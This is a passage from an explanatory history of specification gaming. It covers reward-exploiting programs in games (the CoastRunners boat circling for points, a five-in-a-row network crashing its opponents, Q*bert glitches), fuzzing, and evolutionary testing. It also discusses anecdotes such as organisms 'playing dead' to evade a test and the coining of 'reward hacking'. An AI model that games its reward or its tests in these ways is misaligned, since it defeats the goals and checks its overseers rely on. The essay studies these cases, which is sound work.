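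This would explain why no enemy appeared while the cubes blinked. It would also explain why the same policy succeeded in only eight of 30 games, because the snake had to be in exactly the right place when the last cube changed colour. But ChildOfCv hadn't reproduced the effect and called the explanation just a theory.

### Whose mistake was it?

These exploits took advantage of different people's mistakes, and they can be grouped by whose software or score had to change to stop them.

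| Exploit | Where the mistake was | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Distant move in five-in-a-row | The opponents' programs | Opponents that store only the occupied squares |
| Zombie units in Rise of Atlantis | The game's code | Removing troops of zero or fewer people |
| Grain sales in Rise of Atlantis | The game's rules | A lower minimum price |
| Stomping a Goomba from below in Super Mario Bros. | The game's code | Checking which of the two is higher |
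| Pausing Tetris | The score that playfun used | A score that makes pausing costly |
| Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners | The choice of the game's points as the reward | A reward for finishing |
| Blinking cubes in Q\*bert | The game's code or the emulator | Unknown |

Q\*bert almost certainly behaved in a way its programmer did not intend, since a level should end once the player completes it. Fixing the bug would remove the million points, and the researchers could keep using the score as before.

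CoastRunners had no such bug. Its targets reappeared and gave points as programmed. Giving points for targets is sensible for people, who already know they are in a race. OpenAI's researchers made the mistake of using those points to measure how well the program raced. The boat would have stayed in the lagoon even if the game had no programming errors.

In five-in-a-row, the game and its scoring both worked correctly. The board was infinite, so the distant move was legal, and a program that crashed lost the game. The network won by crashing its opponent, which computer-security specialists would call a denial-of-service attack if a person did it on purpose. It won without getting better at five-in-a-row. The same exploit would have beaten a stronger opponent that stored the board in the same way, but it would have failed against a weak opponent that used memory carefully.

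The crashes in Rise of Atlantis are harder to classify. The zombie units depended on a bug in the game, but crashing the game helped an automated player only because the researchers deleted the losers and had apparently not planned for a match without a loser. They could have fixed either the bug or the selection rule. Fixing only the selection rule, for example by deleting any player that crashed the game, would have left the bug for human players to find.

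### How players talk about glitches

Video game players had long used the words "glitch" and "exploit". A glitch is usually a visible fault in a game, and an exploit is a trick that gains an advantage from a fault or a badly designed rule. One famous glitch in Super Mario Bros. lets players reach a "Minus World", which the screen shows as world −1. Murphy explains that it is really world 36. The trick leaves the number 36 where the game keeps the world number. The game has no character to display for 36, and it reads unrelated data as a description of the level.

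Players don't generally regard using a glitch as dishonest. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, use glitches openly, and for many games they keep separate rankings for runs with and without them. A commenter on the technology news site Slashdot (2018) was surprised that the Freiburg program hadn't used a well-known bug in Q\*bert. If the player jumps towards an enemy as it jumps towards him, the two pass through each other, and with practice it becomes hard to die. The commenter and other players had evidently used this bug for years. Training didn't particularly favour the bug in the Freiburg policies, because it rewarded points, and surviving longer helped only if it earned more of them.

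CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* suggests that people usually use glitches to progress through a game, whereas the program used one only to score. This is only partly right, because people also repeat safe actions for points or money, which they call farming. Boredom usually stops them. Salge and colleagues found that many of their players' winning strategies were boring and repetitive, and that human testers tended to avoid them. People would soon tire of circling three targets in a lagoon, but the reward in CoastRunners did not include enjoyment.

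Journalists used players' terms as well as harsher ones. FlowingData's *Computer program learns to play classic Nintendo games* (2015) describes playfun as taking advantage of "glitches", where Murphy had written "bugs". MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) calls the Q\*bert policies "cheating" and refers to "underhanded tricks", although the Freiburg researchers had written neutrally of bugs and interesting solutions.

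Among people, whether an exploit is cheating depends largely on what the players have agreed. In 2007 students at Montana State University also held a tournament of five-in-a-row programs, and the assignment instructions, *Program 4*, include the rule "No cheating!" The instructor had tried to make the program that ran the matches robust, and asked students not to exploit any flaws he had missed. Unlike a student who wrote every line of an entry, a student who evolved one, as in Austin ten years earlier, could break that rule without knowing it and would have to watch the games to find out.

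## Programs built to find bugs and security holes

Since the late 1980s, software testers have built programs that search for inputs that make other software fail. These programs work much like the optimisers that found loopholes by accident.

### Random characters

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to the commands he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed ordinary programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the experiment that followed, which tested programs with random characters. Barton Miller also included the idea in a list of projects for his graduate operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in autumn 1988.

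The researchers wrote a program called fuzz, which produces streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 Unix utilities. Utilities are the standard programs that come with the operating system, such as text editors and compilers. Most of the streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long. Some contained only printable characters, and others also contained control characters. The researchers counted a failure whenever a utility crashed or hung (usually meaning that it ran without end).

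| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC VAX | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| Hewlett-Packard | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Xenix on an Intel 386 | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

AIX had gone through commercial product testing, but its utilities failed about as often as the others.

One of the most common causes of crashes was a program writing its input into a fixed space in memory without checking whether it would fit. The Internet worm, a program that spread itself across thousands of computers in 1988, got into some of them through the same kind of mistake. In another case, a random string crashed a command shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands. The shell repeated the string in an error message, and the printing routine treated part of it as a formatting instruction. The researchers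 then wrote a variant by hand that made most versions of the shell try to print a number 888,888,888 characters wide.

The test was an extremely weak check of correctness. A sorting program that always returned an empty list would have passed it. That did little harm, because Miller and colleagues only wanted an easy way to find some of the faults and didn't claim that the programs that passed were correct.

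They called their work testing and the faults "bugs", and warned that some might be security holes. They also offered bug reports and fixes for the programs they had crashed. Hayman (1990), in *Reliability of Unix utilities*, recommended the article to other Unix programmers and described the input as "random 8-bit junk". The method became known as fuzzing, after the program. In 2018 the security company Trail of Bits used the original tools to look for bugs in a current version of Linux (*Fuzzing Like It's 1989*, 2018).

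### Fuzzers with a score

The original fuzz program kept no record of which inputs had come close to causing a failure, so it was sampling at random rather than optimising. Many later fuzzers use feedback from the program under test. A well-known one is American Fuzzy Lop, which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It adds small markers to the program to record which parts of the code each input causes to run. If an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further; otherwise, it usually discards it. This is an evolutionary algorithm whose score is the amount of new code reached.

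Suppose a program reads a file and continues only if the first four bytes have particular values. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes this check about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program checks the bytes one after another, and each correct byte leads to new code, a fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random will get the next one right about once in 1,024 tries and keep it, so it needs about 4,096 tries for all four. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, getting only some of them right doesn't lead to new code, and the fuzzer again needs billions of tries unless it has some other way to learn the values.

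The score is still a proxy for finding bugs, because a fuzzer can spend hours collecting new paths through code that has none. This wastes computing time, but it doesn't make a sound program look faulty, since the fuzzer reports a bug only when the program fails.

### Feldt's second use for his evolved programs

Robert Feldt turned to automated testing after the aircraft brakes he was evolving exploited a fault in his simulator. Lehman and colleagues credit that experiment with the ideas of using evolution to find bugs and to learn what a piece of software should be required to do, both of which Feldt went on to develop. They add that later researchers counted his papers among the important early works behind search-based software engineering, a field that treats programming tasks as searches for a high score.

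Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, pursued the second idea. He took 400 brake controllers, the best from 25 evolutionary runs at each of 16 settings, and tested them all on the same 10,000 simulated landings. He then calculated the share of controllers that failed each landing, which gave him a map of the difficult cases. Light, fast aircraft were difficult because the controllers braked them too hard for the pilot. Heavy, fast aircraft tended to run out of runway or overload the hook.

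The map also raised questions about the requirements. Some failures clustered just below certain combinations of weight and speed, because the specification limited the hook's pull only at those points. No controller overloaded the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and perhaps cheaper one might do. He warned that the map might reflect the peculiarities of evolved programs rather than the difficulty of the problem, since his controllers had no memory of their own and controllers written by a human programmer might.

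For the first idea he designed a workbench called WISE, which he describes in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002). While a developer writes a program and its specification, an algorithm modelled on biological systems searches for tests that show the developer something new about how the program behaves. The developer's reactions guide the search, which looks for templates that can each generate many tests. In a case study, a prototype for the programming language Ruby found tests that exposed faults in both the program and its specification.

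In the thesis, Feldt compares the search to an organism that exploits a niche, and writes that it "exploits the behavior of the software being developed". He meant this as a recommendation, though in another report from the same year he had used "exploit" for what the aircraft brakes did to his simulator.

### Evolving goals in a football game

Electronic Arts, which published the FIFA football games, also wanted to find flaws before its customers did. One of its employees worked with computer scientists at the University of Calgary on a method that evolved sequences of button presses. *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games* (Chan, Denzinger and colleagues, 2004) describes sequences for FIFA-99 that produced what the researchers called "unwanted behavior".

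For the published example, the researchers looked for sequences of actions in the football game that led from the kick-off to a goal almost every time. A player who knows such a sequence can win without effort. They chose this example partly because they didn't want to reveal too many of the game's real weaknesses.

Each candidate was a list of actions such as pass, shoot or move left. The computer played it ten times from the same kick-off, because the game includes random events. Lower scores were better. If the team scored a goal without losing the ball, the run's score was the number of actions taken, which favoured short sequences. Otherwise, the run received a penalty at every step. The penalty grew with the ball's distance from the opponents' goal and was very large whenever the opponents had the ball. A sequence that came close to a goal therefore scored better than one that lost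 the ball in midfield, and the search could improve it gradually.

The search also altered sequences most often at the action where the team had lost the ball. Early experiments without this refinement were not very successful.

At first the researchers flagged every sequence that scored in all ten runs, but some of these failed to score when replayed at normal speed. They found that the game's random number generator was "not so random" if the game called it very often in a short time. Ten quick runs could therefore be so similar that a sequence that scored in one scored in all of them. The optimiser had found an unexpected flaw in how the researchers measured success. They added 100 further runs for each flagged sequence, spread out in time, and kept only sequences that scored in at least 80 of them. About 100 sequences passed.

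In one sequence, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line near the corner. A defender runs after it, judges that it will go out and slows down. The winger catches up and passes to a free teammate, who scores. Chan and colleagues thought this would be realistic and amusing once in a game, but they objected to the defender making the same mistake every time. Few people would have discovered the sequences by playing, and the researchers noted that the timing would be difficult for a person to repeat.

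A year later, Denzinger, Loose and colleagues tested corner kicks, where the player also chooses the target and angle of the kick, in *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games*. They evolved the targets and angles in one population and the actions that followed the kick in another. After a little over three minutes, the search found a corner that led to a goal every time if the receiving player stepped left and shot.

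They had also counted a penalty kick as a success, and to their surprise the search found more ways to win penalties than to score. One sequence switches control away from the attacker who has the ball. The game then steers him almost out of the penalty area, where a defender needlessly brings him down from behind. A person would be unlikely to give up control at that moment, so the game's testers had little reason to check what happened next.

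### Seven machines in Las Vegas

In 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest to build software that could find and repair security flaws faster than attackers could use them. As an example of the problem, it pointed to Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams started, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

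DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge took its format from Capture the Flag, a contest in which human security experts defend their own programs and attack their rivals'. In the final, each team's machine played without human help on a network cut off from the outside world. The machines received previously unanalysed programs that DARPA had commissioned for the contest, with flaws hidden in them. A machine could patch its own copy of a program and submit an input that demonstrated a flaw in its opponents' copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in about nine hours and twelve minutes, or a little under six minutes per round.

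A machine's score for each program was a measure of how well its own copy still worked, multiplied by a factor for resisting attacks and another for successful attacks on opponents. If the copy no longer did its job, the score was zero, however secure the copy was. GenProg had often "repaired" a program by deleting a feature, but in this contest that could reduce a machine's score for the program to zero.

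Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from a team called TECHx, came second, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a method that treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down a particular path. The organisers of DEF CON, a large hacker conference that opened the next day, invited Mayhem to their own Capture the Flag tournament. It was the first machine to take part, and it finished last.

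DARPA described its Cyber Grand Challenge as both defense and hacking. In *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), it presented the aim as "automated cyber defense" and called the event "the world's first all-hacking tournament". The next day, DARPA (2016) changed this to the first "all-machine cyber hacking tournament".

Journalists tended to emphasize the attacking side of the contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mayhem the Hacker-Bot Wins $2M DARPA Challenge* calls it an "auto-hacking contest", and a PC Magazine headline, which the winning team, ForAllSecure, reprinted in *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC*, uses the phrase "DARPA Hacking Challenge". Firstpost's *“Mayhem” wins DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) says the contest was meant to teach computers "to launch and defend against cyber attacks". IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Supercomputers Seek and Destroy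 Software Bugs in DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* instead describes the mission as finding and patching flaws.

DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Its finalists combined such methods with language models to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software.

### Test, attack or hack

If Feldt had been testing his simulator, his algorithm would have succeeded within a few generations by finding a fault in it. He could have used the same algorithm and the same score. Most testing programs score inputs for causing failures or coming close to them, whereas Feldt scored his brakes for stopping aircraft. But both kinds of program try many inputs, build on the ones that score highest, and have no information about which results their makers would welcome.

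What such a search is called mostly depends on who wanted the flaw found. Electronic Arts wanted to know about the weak defenders in its game, so the researchers called the search "testing". In Las Vegas, the same flaw could be part of both defence and attack within a single round, because one machine might patch it in its own copy while another used it against a rival's.

DARPA is a partial exception, since it spoke of hacking even though it had arranged for the flaws to be there and wanted the machines to find them. It had borrowed both the contest and the word from human hackers. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the machines were also built to break into other machines' software, so "hacking" described their purpose.

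## Bug, cheating or discovery: how researchers judged the cases at the time

Feldt and Sims were not looking for faults in their simulators, so they had to decide afterwards what to call the things their programs had found. Researchers in this position had no agreed word. They described rather similar behaviour as bugs, loopholes, exploits, debugging and even a new kind of sensor, and many wrote nothing about it.

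### Ninety stories from a mailing list

Most of what outsiders know about these judgements comes from a collection organised by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic. It grew out of a suggestion that a colleague, Elizabeth Ostrowski, had made in a laboratory at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. The three organisers sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution (evolution inside computers), and anyone whose story they accepted became a co-author. They chose 27 anecdotes from over 90 submissions for the version they posted in March 2018. The final version, which the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020, contained 32.

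"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four groups. "Selection gone wild" holds cases where the score rewarded something other than what the researcher meant, such as Sims's falling towers. "Unintended debugging" holds exploits of faults in software or hardware. The other two groups hold successes, one for solutions that were better than anyone had expected and one for solutions that resembled something in nature.

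Lehman and colleagues write that researchers had usually treated such results as obstacles. They fixed the bug, changed the experiment and moved on, and the results survived only as stories told at conferences. The introduction to *Digital Evolution* (2018), a Software Engineering Daily interview with the three organisers, says more bluntly that researchers usually throw these results away. Lehman and colleagues partly blame scientific publishing. Papers report the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise. Surprise is also subjective, and the exploits were seldom relevant to the question under study.

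The collection's further claim that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature" goes too far. Lenat published H59 in 1983, and Sims his warning about energy leaks in 1994. The collection itself cites a 1999 paper on the subject.

The organisers also wanted to persuade biologists who dismissed digital evolution as only a simulation, so the collection's tone is mostly admiring. It calls evolution "creative" throughout and compares it to a lawyer who finds a subtle loophole. The individual stories use harsher words. They describe Krcah's somersaulting poles as "another cheat", Sims's swimmers as finding new ways to cheat, and the program that deleted GenProg's target files as a "rogue candidate". "Bug", "loophole" and "exploit" appear throughout. "Hacking" appears only in the phrase "reward hacking", in the closing discussion, where Lehman and colleagues list problems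 that worry AI safety researchers and treat the phrase as another name for wireheading.

Some readers laughed at the programmers instead. Improbable Research, the organisation behind the Ig Nobel Prizes, announced the paper in 2018 under the headline *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*.

### Carbon atoms at a single point

In one story, the two sides of a project disagreed about who was to blame for a bad result. William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, and his physicist colleagues were using a genetic algorithm to search for a new form of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The algorithm instead put every atom in the same place. The irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked in return why the physicists' model of the forces between atoms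 had not accounted for that case.

Lehman and colleagues don't name the model, but a standard formula shows how a respectable one can fail in this way. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

energy = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. If two atoms at an ordinary distance move closer together, the repulsion soon dominates and the energy climbs steeply, as it should. But the first term can never exceed A, while the second grows without limit as r shrinks. At very small distances the formula therefore gives enormous negative energies, and at r = 0 the energy is minus infinity.

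A physicist who starts with atoms at sensible distances and moves them gradually will not get past the energy barrier created by their repulsion, but a mutation can move an atom across it in one step. Selection compares only the energies before and after.

The physicists' question assumed that the algorithm had access to laws of physics outside their model, and the team was right that it had none. But the physicists had tested the model on arrangements that occur in nature, and the team had chosen to use it on arrangements that don't. Preventing the failure required knowing that atoms cannot overlap, which any physicist knows, and that a search will try overlapping them, which is familiar to people who run evolutionary algorithms. The model needed an explicit rule against overlapping atoms, and neither side had thought to write one.

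The physicists' decision to end the collaboration after a second impossible result was reasonable, because they could not know how many more rules they would need. The collection suggests that they may have wanted a problem solver rather than an "edge case detector". This is a guess from Punch's side, as he co-wrote the collection and it quotes nothing from the physicists except their question. The story is also undated.

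Marc Schoenauer, a French researcher in evolutionary computation, had a similar experience. His team tried to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate layout by a standard criterion in geology, which depends on how the waves line up. The algorithm found layouts with very high scores, which delighted the team until an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert said that nobody "having even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept them as a solution. Punch's team had also failed to get what it wanted, a new form of carbon, but Schoenauer's team made its failure the subject of a 1999 paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*.

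### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990, Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, got a result that would have been considered a fault in almost any other program. In his system, Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory. Ray deliberately made the copying unreliable so that mutations would occur, and Tierra removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. It had no fitness function, because Ray rejected fixed ones as "dead ended". He predicted that freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation" that nobody would think of.

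Ray wrote the first creature, the ancestor, by hand. Of its 80 instructions, 48 did nothing when they ran, according to Ray (1995). He arranged these 48 in groups of four, called templates, which marked twelve places in the code, including its beginning, its end and the copying procedure. To call the copying procedure, a creature gave a template, and the system looked for the complementary one.

The complementary template could be in another creature's code. A mutant that had lost its own copying procedure could therefore still reproduce by running the procedure of a neighbour with a matching template. The best-known parasite of this kind was 45 instructions long. If copying time is proportional to length, it took a little over half as long to copy as the ancestor did.

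Hosts then evolved templates that the parasites could not match, and new parasites evolved that got around this. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Some creatures cooperated by running parts of each other's code, and "social cheaters" stole processors from the cooperators. "Cheater" here is a biologist's term for an organism that benefits from cooperation without contributing, not a criticism of the experiment.

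All this happened the first time the system ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend years adjusting it. In 1992 he told the University of Delaware Messenger, "Innovation was the surprising thing". By then the smallest creature had 22 instructions and the largest had over 23,000. The smallest reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Its shorter length would explain only a factor of about 3.6, so it must also have copied each instruction in fewer steps.

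Parasites in Ray's Tierra used their neighbours' copying code, much as H59 in Eurisko took credit from other heuristics. Lenat had to stop H59, but Ray had set his creatures no task that parasitism could spoil. Parasites also fitted his aim, which James Madison University's *Tierra* quotes as "to synthesize rather than simulate life", since they are a large part of life.

### Circuits that used what was around them

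Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved electronic circuits on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections a user can rearrange by loading a new program. The evolutionary algorithm proposed an arrangement, which was loaded onto the chip and scored by measuring how well the chip performed. The task was to tell a high tone from a lower one with 100 cells. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a press article copied on swisswuff.ch, says the task "appeared impossible for a human designer".

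After 5,000 generations, a circuit could distinguish the tones perfectly. Thompson then switched off the cells not connected to the working part, expecting no effect, but the circuit got worse. Those cells were apparently influencing the others through some electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would not have considered. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit also worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

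*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) presented the result as "a highly efficient circuit" that exploration beyond conventional design methods had made possible. Thompson, who had first given the paper at a conference in 1996, wanted to find out what evolution could do with real silicon, so the circuit's dependence on one chip was among the most interesting results. An engineer who wanted to load the design onto a thousand chips would have called that dependence a failure, and a machine-learning researcher might have called it overfitting.

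Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's case came closer to a full exploit. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, and let an evolutionary algorithm arrange a few transistors to make one. The evolved circuit had the right kind of output. But according to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), Latest Electronic Products' copy of a *New Scientist* story, they examined the circuit and found that it behaved like a radio receiver, picking up its signal from outside instead of generating one.

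If the test checked only the output, it could not distinguish a circuit that generated a signal from one that relayed an outside signal. The radio was useless as an oscillator because it would have had nothing to relay without the outside signal. GenProg's empty list passed its tests for a similar reason, because they did not check where a sorted output had come from.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), nevertheless published the circuit as a finding about how new senses evolve. They compare it with the small bones of the mammalian ear, which had been jaw bones in reptiles and gill arches in fish. The abstract, reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, describes the radio as only the second device to acquire its sensors by a process like natural evolution. The first was an electrochemical "ear" built by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. Bird and Layzell argue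 that simulations could hardly produce such sensors, because a simulation contains only the stimuli its programmer puts in. A simulator would have included stray radio waves only if someone had thought to add them.

Press coverage was enthusiastic too. In *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Cunliffe (2002) forwarded the opening of the *New Scientist* story to a mailing list for Python programming teachers. According to the story, the circuit had stunned engineers with an "accidental reinvention of the radio". Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) mentioned that other evolved oscillators, which did "play within the rules", were also very hard to analyse. The phrase implies that the radio had broken the rules, though nobody had written a rule against receiving a signal.

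### The words in the first reports

The table gives the earliest known report of each case and the words that report uses for what the program did. Later reports of the same case often use different words.

| Case | When it happened | First known report | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's fleets | 1981–82 | Lenat, 1983 | loopholes, anomalies |
| Eurisko's H59 | by 1983 | Lenat, 1983 | bug, finessing |
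| Parasites in Tierra | 1990 | Ray, 1991 | parasites, exploitation |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | by 1994 | Sims, 1994 | bugs that creatures exploit |
| Thompson's circuit | 1996 | Thompson, 1996 | highly efficient circuit |
| Piles of underground rocks | by 1999 | Schoenauer and colleagues, 1999 | debugging the fitness function |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | about 1997 | Feldt, 2002 | exploit, debugging |
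| Evolved radio | by 2002 | Bird and Layzell, 2002 | radio, novel sensor |
| Zombie units in Rise of Atlantis | by 2008 | Salge and colleagues, 2008 | exploits, loopholes, bugs |
| GenProg's empty list | by 2013 | Weimer, 2013 | a comparison with a whiny child |
| Mario's stomp from below | 2013 | Murphy, 2013 | exploiting a bug |
| Circling boat in CoastRunners | 2016 | OpenAI, 2016 | misspecified reward function |
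| Q\*bert's blinking cubes | 2018 | Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2018 | in-game bug |
| Distant move in five-in-a-row | 1997 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | memory bomb |
| Carbon atoms at one point | no date | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | edge case |
| Ofria's organisms | about 2001 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | playing dead |

The list doesn't include "cheating", though the word is common in retellings. Journalists introduced it in accounts of H59 and Q\*bert, and the 2018 collection did so for Sims's creatures. People who had watched a program run usually named the fault, while those who told the story later tended to describe the program as a character. Sims doesn't fit this division neatly, because he used the word on his own web page and co-authored the collection.

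### What decided the label

Researchers were more likely to call a surprising result a success if they could use it. The clearest case comes from Babak Hodjat's trial of a system for running evolution on many computers. The test problem was a multiplexer, a device that passes on one chosen input out of several, and the evolved programs solved it with fewer rules than it seemed to need. The experimenters expected to find that the programs were exploiting a bug in the scoring. They checked the smallest program on every possible input, and it was right each time. It had saved rules by relying on the order in which the system evaluated them. The result had looked just like Feldt's suspiciously good brakes, and it counted as a success only because this check, unlike Feldt's, found no bug.

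In a second case, Antoine Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to collect fast gaits for a six-legged robot, one for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so that a damaged robot could choose one that still worked. They assumed the robot could not walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground. The algorithm found a gait in which it turned over and walked on its elbows. This met the literal requirement, as a falling tower had met Sims's, but a robot with broken feet could use it, and Lehman and colleagues list it among the solutions that exceeded expectations.

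Usefulness doesn't explain the radio or the parasites, since neither did anything an engineer wanted. A second possibility is that the label depended on where the fault lay. When the software was faulty, people called the result a bug, but when the behaviour happened in real silicon, there was no faulty software to blame. This fits Thompson and Bird, but a bug could also be present without any exploit. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm and noticed that training took about five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached the target, by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back so that the whole arm swung round. Nobody could reasonably have called that cheating, since the fault was the researchers' and the controllers did the task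 in spite of it.

It also mattered whether the researchers were studying evolution or wanted a product. One example comes from the digital organisms of Avida, the system that Ofria helped to develop. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that the populations fell into two groups, and one turned out to have genomes about twice as long as the ancestor's 50 instructions. An organism copies its genome one instruction at a time in a loop, and an "if" instruction ends the loop when the last one has been copied. A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the check ran only after every two copies.

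Suppose the genome has 51 instructions. The copying reaches the end after 51 instructions, but the check runs only after every second one, so it misses the end. The copying starts again from the beginning and reaches the end a second time after 102 instructions. Because 102 is even, the check catches it, and the offspring has exactly two copies of the genome. A programmer would normally call this a bug, but the Avida researchers recognised a parallel to genome duplication in living things, and the collection lists it under convergence with biology.

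But people who studied evolution also removed exploits. Ofria worked hard to remove the organisms that stopped copying themselves during his test, and Clune and his colleagues shuffled the food and poison as soon as they understood how their networks were doing so well. Both groups were trying to answer a specific question, and the exploits let the organisms or networks avoid the conditions needed to answer it. How researchers judged a surprise seems to have depended mostly on whether it helped with a question they cared about.

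A single conversation could change how a researcher judged a case. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When he increased this penalty, most populations lost the genes for the molecule, but some consistently kept them. He found that the surviving genes overlapped with essential ones, so a mutation could hardly remove one without breaking the other. He thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software, until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. The finding was later published.

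Bird and Layzell also changed their question, writing about sensors after asking for an oscillator, as did Schoenauer, who wrote about debugging after asking for a map of the rocks. Punch's physicists wanted only a form of carbon, so an edge case in their own model was of no use to them.

### Had the researchers simply overlooked something?

A sceptic can say that these cases were neither discovery nor cheating. The researcher defined the space of possible candidates and the score, and the high-scoring candidate was in that space from the start. On this view, the researcher had simply overlooked part of the space.

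This is logically correct, and it is a useful corrective to talk of mischievous programs. Lehman and colleagues respond by citing the theorem that for many computer programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows it. The theorem is the weaker reply because it concerns programs in general, including ones that may never stop. Sims's test lasted ten simulated seconds, and anyone could have worked out what a tall tower would do in that time.

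A better reply to the claim that people "overlooked" these exploits is that there were too many possible designs to check. A computer that checked a billion designs every second would need 10^41 seconds to get through all the possible versions of a single ship in Lenat's war game. The sceptic can answer that people only had to think about kinds of design, which is fair for some exploits. Before the first run, Krcah could have asked what score a tall creature that did nothing would get. The answer is much less convincing for the isolated cells on Thompson's chip, because conventional design gave him no reason to think that they could matter.

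Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici wondered whether evolution would find the textbook way of steering robots towards a light. Some of the robots spun instead, which looked inefficient but turned out to be better in some ways. The spinners still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design couldn't correct its course fast enough. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and were less likely to get stuck in corners. Some other robots backed into the light while facing the dark. Watson and Ficici learned about both robots and their own assumptions from what they had overlooked.

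The sceptic's point also doesn't solve the practical problem. A loophole in the scoring does the same damage to a project whether one attributes the result to the program's ingenuity or the designer's oversight.

### How far the stories can be trusted

The collection's great strength is that its contributors mostly tell their own stories. Lehman and colleagues call it "fact-checked", though they do not describe the checks. Comparison with older documents, as with Feldt's brakes and GenProg's deleted target files, suggests that the outlines are reliable and the details less so. Sims, Feldt, Weimer and the Freiburg group left earlier records that readers can compare with the later versions. For Punch's carbon, the five-in-a-row tournament and the organisms that played dead, the only accounts seem to be recollections from years later.

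The collection is poor evidence of how often programs exploited loopholes. The organisers asked for surprising stories and kept about a third of those they received as a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. If the researchers on those mailing lists had run 1,000 projects, 90 submissions would mean a good story from about 9 per cent of them. If they had run 20,000, it would be less than half of 1 per cent. Many of the stories describe successes rather than exploits, so the share with exploits would be lower still. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", but they base this more on their experience of the field than on the stories.

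They may well be right. Exploits that researchers fixed and forgot, or that nobody noticed, never reached the mailing list, so there must be more exploits than anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners on how often they are surprised, but note that the results would still depend on self-reports.

The more reliable figures come from studies where researchers checked a single system's results one by one, such as GenProg's patches or the Freiburg group's games of Q\*bert.

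## How "hacking" became the word, from computer rooms to reward hacking

Nobody called the programs' behavior hacking in the first reports of the cases described so far. Programmers already used the word for clever or slapdash work on machines, and from the early 1980s the public used it for breaking into computers. AI researchers who worried about programs tampering with their own rewards called this "wireheading", a term that goes back to experiments on rats. In 2016 the phrase "reward hacking" brought these ideas together.

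### Model railways and telephones

The oldest known technical use of the word comes from the Tech Model Railroad Club, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Slice of MIT's *Happy 60th Birthday to the Word "Hack"* (2015), the club's minutes for 5 April 1955 record that a Mr Eccles wanted "anyone working or hacking on the electrical system" to turn the power off first to avoid blowing fuses. The verb had meant chopping roughly at something for centuries, but in the minutes it seems to mean tinkering.

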